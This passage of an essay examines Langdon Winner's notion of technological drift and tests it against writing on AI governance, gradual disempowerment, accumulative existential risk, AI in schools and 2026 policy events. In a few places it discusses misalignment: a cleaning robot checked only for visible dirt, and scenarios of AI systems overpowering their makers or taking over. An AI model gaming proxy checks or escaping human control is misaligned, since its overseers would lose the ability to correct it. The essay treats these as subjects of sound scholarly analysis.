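The first half of the dilemma held here, because an assessment in 1930 would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. The second half held only partly, because control came late but did come, through an agreement that bound competitors to stop together. Few companies made CFCs and those companies could sell substitutes, which made CFCs unusually easy to phase out compared with a technology like the car.

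Andrews recommends both ways of thinking about effects and ways of getting the right people to discuss them in time. Forecasters can reason from historical analogies, study how people actually work, or build models of whole systems. Each method has its weaknesses. Early thinking about drones relied on analogies with manned aircraft, and many military strategists went on judging drones by payload and speed after cheap civilian ones appeared, and were slow to see what these could do in a war. Studying how people work can reveal problems that designers miss. At one hospital, deaths rose significantly after it introduced a computer system for doctors' orders that was supposed to reduce medical errors.

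Because prediction has such limits, Andrews puts much of his hope in learning early, through small trials and careful monitoring. Drug companies test a new drug on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many, and keep studying it after its release. Social media companies, by contrast, run local trials only to check that a product works technically, then release it at scale.

Drug testing is difficult to reconcile with Winner's claim that Western societies prefer not to know the outcomes of innovation too early. These societies insist on knowing quite a lot about a drug before they allow its sale, and they seem to see no contradiction in restricting one. But drug trials are designed for narrow questions, such as whether a pill damages the liver of the person who takes it. No trial of a few hundred people could have shown what television would do to family life. Andrews himself concludes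 that societies are often catching up, trying to prevent harm before a technology spreads widely rather than before it first appears.

### Unplugging in order to learn

Winner's own remedy starts from technologies that people already live with. He agrees that the people who will live with a new technology should take part in designing it, that nonexperts should be able to understand it, and that it should be easy to change and should not foster dependence. But he finds these proposals less than compelling, because existing systems already occupy the space and use the resources, and because nobody knows how to build the alternatives.

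So Winner proposes finding out by disconnecting a technology for a time and studying what happens, a method he calls "epistemological Luddism". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, but Winner wants no smashing and rules out anything that would endanger life or safety. A group would agree in advance to give up the car, the telephone or television, then record the needs, habits and discomforts that emerge, as a doctor might observe an addict in withdrawal. Afterward they would decide whether to take the technology back, and on what terms. A school or a business could likewise disconnect some crucial part of its equipment, put up with the confusion, and ask what the equipment had been for. The option he considers most significant is refusing to repair large systems as they break down.

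This has some merit as a reply to Collingridge. It starts from the premise that people learn what a technology does only after it has become entrenched, and is meant to weaken that entrenchment long enough for them to choose again. It also suits drift well, because people who never decided on an arrangement would get to decide on it once.

The practical problems are serious. A family that gives up its telephone for a month learns what it is like to lack one when everyone else has one, but Winner needs to know what a town without telephones would be like. The last man in Utsjoki to travel by reindeer sled was in much the same position. Discomfort is also ambiguous evidence that people depend too much on a technology, since they would suffer without clean water too and nobody concludes that they depend on it too much.

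Winner's safety condition also rules out experiments with many of the systems on which people depend most, such as hospital electricity. The condition is hard to reconcile with his suggestion about repairs, since water supply and sewers are among the systems he says society props up. Competition is another obstacle, because a firm that gives up a technology as an experiment may not survive long enough to use what it learns. Some effects also last after the technology is removed; for example, putting the snowmobiles away for a winter would not have tamed the reindeer.

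The method probably works best for small groups and for technologies they can safely do without. Andrews mentions the Amish, who deliberate before they let members adopt something new. They show that a group can keep such choices open, but they have a shared religion and a strong hold over their members, and a modern city lacks both.

In the lecture, Winner made a more conventional proposal, that Congress revive the Office of Technology Assessment and add a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. The members, perhaps chosen at random, would do research and organize public debates about coming technical and social changes. Bennett reads this as an attempt to make direct democracy part of a government institution, and connects it with Winner's teacher Sheldon Wolin, who thought that institutions tend to displace the more vital forms of democracy.

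The councils would answer Winner's complaint that assessment belonged to experts. They would also let people who stand to lose from a technology meet before the harm occurs, which interest-group politics does not. But as he describes them, they would only research and debate, so Congress could ignore them, as it ignored the old office, or abolish them. They would know no more than anyone else about a technology's early effects, and American councils could not bind foreign competitors. In a postscript from July 2021, a year after the lecture, Winner wrote that his hopes for them seemed "more remote than ever".

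## How writing on AI uses Winner, and whether drift fits the case

Six searches, two of the web and four of a large archive of research papers, found no text on AI ethics or governance that cites Winner's passage on technological drift. Such searches mostly match titles, abstracts and short excerpts, so they could have missed a footnote or a line in a book chapter. Writers on AI often cite Winner, but usually for the 1980 essay about the overpasses and the tomato harvester.

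Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, complain that philosophers read Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" in isolation from the rest of his work. Their chapter opens *Arrangements of Power*, a collection on Winner's legacy edited by Alice Fox and Darryl Cressman. The uses of the essay they list include a 2004 argument by Lucas Introna and David Wood that facial recognition software is political in the same sense as Moses's bridges, because its design includes some interests and excludes others. Taina Bucher made the same comparison in 2018 for algorithms, which decide, order and filter what people see. Both arguments are about the design of a particular system, which a critic can examine. Drift comes from many systems and many people adapting to them, so examining one design would not reveal it.

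Longo and Coeckelbergh think the narrow reading is a particular problem for AI, whose influence goes well beyond one person using one device. A social media algorithm, unlike a bridge of fixed height, recalibrates constantly, so no single design decision settles its politics. They return to a neglected 1983 essay, "Technologies as Forms of Life", in which Winner wrote that people soon find life scarcely thinkable without telephones, cars and computers. This idea is closer to drift than the overpass example is, but Longo and Coeckelbergh use it mainly to ask how technologies make politics possible at all, not to examine unplanned effects.

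### The 1980 essay applied to AI

Writers who apply the essay to AI disagree about which of its two kinds of political technology AI belongs to. *How AI Is Political* compares AI with traffic infrastructure, which, depending on its design, can help many people get around or keep some from reaching a suitable job. On this view, AI could greatly strengthen democracy if people make the right efforts. In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) think that the other kind, which more or less requires certain political conditions, deserves more attention. They write about AI in government, where an agency that adopts AI needs data, expertise and infrastructure. These needs lead it to partner with private companies, which can gain power over public business as a result.

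This is a technological imperative rather than drift, since officials can sign every one of those contracts knowing exactly what it is for. But the overall shift of power could still be drift if no official ever decides how much power private companies should have in government.

*Intention Is All You Need* (2024) also starts from the essay and concludes that "convergence is the politics of AI". The concern is that generative AI makes culture derivative and stuck. Drift would fit this concern better than the essay does. Presumably nobody designs a chatbot to make culture more uniform, and the effect, if it is real, comes from millions of people using similar systems for their own reasons.

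*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes a case similar to the tomato harvester. The paper studies the "Oversight of AI" hearings that US legislators held in 2023 and 2024, and looks at how industry may weaken regulation by influencing what legislators believe about the technology. One of its examples is public funding for a national AI research infrastructure, which supporters described as "democratizing" access to research. The paper argues that the money pushes research toward the massive models that industry wants to spread, much as public research in California suited large farms. If that is right, "drift" is the wrong word for this part of AI policy, because it has a fairly definite direction.

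The belief that technological change is inevitable may help produce this direction. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. For example, a legislator who thinks the course of AI is fixed has little reason to ask who chose it.

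### Ends that change to fit the means

Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the 1977 book, connects Winner's idea of reverse adaptation with Robert Merton's observation that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how becomes valuable for its own sake. In reverse adaptation, people already have a tool and gradually redefine their goal as something the tool can do, whereas they normally think they choose a goal and then look for a tool.

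Gabriel and Ghazavi take up this idea in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) without using the name. They say Winner suggested that people with powerful tools are tempted to adapt their ends to their means. They also mention a related argument by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that AI favors centralized government because it needs large amounts of data and computing power. Their bibliography includes Winner's 1977 book, but the only work of his they discuss is the 1980 essay.

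Their main subject is alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values, and one of their examples shows why reverse adaptation matters for it. Because checking everything a cleaning robot does would take a lot of time, its designers might check only for visible dirt. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that shortcuts like this make the robot more likely to go wrong. Reverse adaptation would also change the robot's owner, who after some years might call any floor clean if it has no visible dirt. The robot would then be doing just what its owner wants, so a test of whether it satisfied the owner's preferences would find no problem.

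Gabriel and Ghazavi have a partial answer. They want AI to embody principles that the people it affects would widely endorse after an inclusive discussion, rather than simply follow preferences, which can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Such a discussion might catch the change in what "clean" means, but the people in it would have lived with the robots, and their principles may have shifted too.

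They are more hopeful about foresight than Winner is. They allow that the cumulative growth of technology may be hard to foresee, but think that some foresight is possible and that designers are therefore responsible for using it. They also think designers should ask early on whether to develop a technology at all. Winner would agree with the last point, but his account of drift suggests a limit to the rest, because a designer can study one system carefully and still have little idea what it will do in combination with other people's systems.

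### Whether people are still sleepwalking

Winner's later term "technological somnambulism", from the 1983 essay, means sleepwalking through technical change without examining it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism* explains that people concentrate on how a new technology works and what they can use it for, and ignore how it reshapes what they do. This failing differs from the "unintention" of the 1977 book, in which people half hope for the unplanned effects that a sleepwalker isn't thinking about.

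*Are We Still Sleepwalking?*, another chapter in *Arrangements of Power*, examines whether the charge still holds for AI. Its abstract on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, notes a strong recent push for responsible technologies that anticipate ethical concerns and build human values into their design. This suggests, "at first glance", that people have woken up.

There are at least two reasons to doubt it. First, responsible design usually concerns one product at a time. A company can remove a bias from its hiring software without anyone asking what will happen to job seekers once most employers use such software. Second, paying attention ends somnambulism, but it does not necessarily end drift, which happens when nobody guides the process. A society could argue about AI every day and still drift if nobody had the power to act on the conclusions.

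*Technical Alienation, AI, and Autonomous Technology*, also in the collection, makes the most direct use of the book in which drift appears. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it treats Winner's problem of autonomous technology as one of alienation, roughly the condition of people who face their own creations as an outside power, and uses his work to examine how AI is centralizing knowledge and power. If AI keeps moving power toward a few firms, however, the change has a consistent direction. That would make AI, like the tomato harvester, a poor example of drift even if nobody planned the result.

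### Similar arguments from other starting points

Some writers on AI risk describe slow, unplanned losses of control without starting from Winner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI system tries to seize power. None of the six claims that make up its argument mentions Winner.

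"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. If AI replaces human workers, money will mostly stop flowing to them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will also have little reason to represent its citizens.

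Competition drives the change. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to companies that do not, and people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to replace them. The losses also reinforce one another. For example, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money on changing the law and public opinion.

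Kulveit and colleagues write that social systems might "drift" further from what people want, but they use the word differently from Winner. Their drift has a definite direction, away from human influence, and they expect that it could end in an irreversible catastrophe. Their argument relies on competition, while Winner's relies on consequences that nobody intended. They also identify a protection that his examples take for granted, which is that people are still needed. The Skolts lost most of their reindeer, but a snowmobile still needed a driver. If people are no longer needed, they may not be able to adapt to the new conditions as the victims of drift do.

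Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to catastrophe. The paper's "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller harms, including misinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, gradually weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. Most writers on AI existential risk instead imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. Like drift, the accumulative hypothesis depends on effects that pile up. But drift need not end in collapse. The city in Winner's example, for example, can stay noisy indefinitely. Many of the harms Kasirzadeh lists are also deliberate, such as cyberattacks, even if no one chooses their combined effect.

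*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts and finds that they both assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. Drift does not depend on this assumption. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, employers and schools would spend years adjusting to the systems they already have, and those adjustments could together produce a result nobody wanted.

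The closest match to drift may be "diffusion of responsibility", a category in *TASRA*, where Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms by who is accountable. They first ask whether any unified group was responsible for the technology, and if none was, the harm falls into this category. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

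The crash was too fast to be a good example of drift, since nobody had time to adapt. One of their invented stories is a better example. Scientists release a free program that predicts things about people, and employers use it to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them begin to steal. The police use the program too, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the arrests make the predictions worse. Every user has a narrow and understandable reason for using the program, and together they create a class of outcasts.

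When a unified group did create the technology, Critch and Russell classify harms by what the group expected. They distinguish harms that turn out bigger or worse than expected from "willful indifference", in which the creators expect a harm and allow it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. This improves on Winner, who separates effects that people could have foreseen from those they could not, but does not ask which of the makers actually foresaw them. However, their classification is built mainly around creators, so it covers users less, and in Sevettijärvi the users did most of the adapting.

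Kasirzadeh, like Critch and Russell, gives a short history of the fear of AI, from the novelist Samuel Butler through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to I. J. Good. Neither history mentions Winner, which is understandable because both are mostly about machines that escape or overpower their makers. But the flash crash and the hiring story are about what happens among people and institutions, which was Winner's subject.

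In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that always acts in humanity's interest. People let it make more and more of their decisions because it decides better than they do. Their own skills then decline, so taking a decision back means accepting an even worse outcome. Krook compares the result to putting humanity under a legal guardian. The argument depends heavily on the premise that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, which many people will not fully accept, since they already leave some decisions to doctors and accountants. The scenario also differs from drift because each person can see at least part of the trade as it happens.

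*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses "drifting" as a technical term, but takes it from the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit and does not cite Winner. Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways into a life-changing commitment. In "opting", a person faces the choice and makes it knowingly. In "converting", as Ji uses the term, pressure moves the person into a new outlook. In "drifting", the person takes a series of small steps without noticing that the steps are becoming hard to reverse.

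Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. A system might rank several careers, for example, and someone who follows its top recommendation may feel that the choice was free. One of Ji's examples is a student who takes up computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler programming tasks that beginners used to do. Institutions can change their aims in a similar way. Ji observes that once they rely on AI, they come to treat need as a predicted cost and merit as a score, which is very close to reverse adaptation.

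Ullmann-Margalit describes drifting by a person or a group making a major commitment, while Winner describes drift in a whole society. One can occur without the other. The last man in Utsjoki to give up his sled probably knew quite well what he was losing, even though his community had drifted. The difference also affects the remedies. Ji wants institutions to record the assumptions behind their AI recommendations and to offer people a second chance when a recommended path fails. A college could do this for a student, but it is hard to see what institution could do it for a society.

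### AI in schools

None of these writers tests Winner's idea on AI in schools, and the application that follows is new. Students began using chatbots for schoolwork soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly without any school deciding that they should. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026).

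The way chatbots spread among students looks much like drift. Chatbot makers were building general-purpose assistants, and homework was one of many uses. Anyone could have predicted that some students would have a chatbot write their essays. No school board voted for this situation, and a teacher who goes back to handwritten tests is adapting to it.

But people noticed much sooner than Winner's account would suggest. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, within weeks of its release, and lifted the block that May. Unlike the Skolts, the city had a chance to decide, and it did so twice before the ban of 2026. Researchers also responded sooner than they did with children and television, when Winner says they waited almost thirty years. By 2024, a systematic review cited by Krook had already covered how relying too much on AI dialogue systems affects students'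 thinking.

A school district's limited control over students' lives is therefore a better explanation than inattention. Students could reach chatbots on their own phones and home computers, so a district could not keep them from using the technology by refusing it. Drift fits the use that grew outside the schools' authority better than it fits what the districts did.

The bans of 2026 are partly a belated response, but they also have something in common with Winner's proposal to disconnect a technology for a time and study what happens. For anyone to learn from them, the districts would need to measure how students were doing beforehand and compare them with students in similar districts that had no ban. Comparing New York's middle schools with its high schools would show very little, because the students are different ages.

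### Attempts to steer

Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* draws on the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph to argue that democracies can and must oversee AI. It reasons that people can govern innovations because people make them. But making a technology doesn't guarantee control over it, as the supertanker shows. Still, people made several serious attempts to steer AI in 2026, which count against any claim that societies simply let it develop unchecked.

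On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Winner's argument about interest groups that form too late fits these votes poorly. A data center is large and needs land, power and water, so its neighbors can tell that they have an interest in it and can organize before the next one goes up. People whose work AI will change in five years may not know yet that they will be affected. The votes can affect where companies build, and perhaps how fast, but they do not decide what anyone does with AI models.

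In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories plainly did not want to leave the outcome to chance, so "unintention" describes them poorly. Their appeal for an international effort suggests that they saw rivalry as the obstacle. Still, they were asking for the means to steer, which implies that they thought the existing means were inadequate.

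Some developers predict that AI will have enormous effects and keep developing it. In 2023, as Critch and Russell note, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies went on building more powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued publicly for laws that would make AI companies disclose how they test for dangers.

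If harms of this kind occur, they will not be drift for these developers, who foresaw them. "Willful indifference" does not quite fit either, because these developers publish their warnings and ask for regulation. They are more like the later snowmobile buyers, who could not stop on their own, but the leading AI companies are also like the early buyers, whose advantage forced everyone else to follow.
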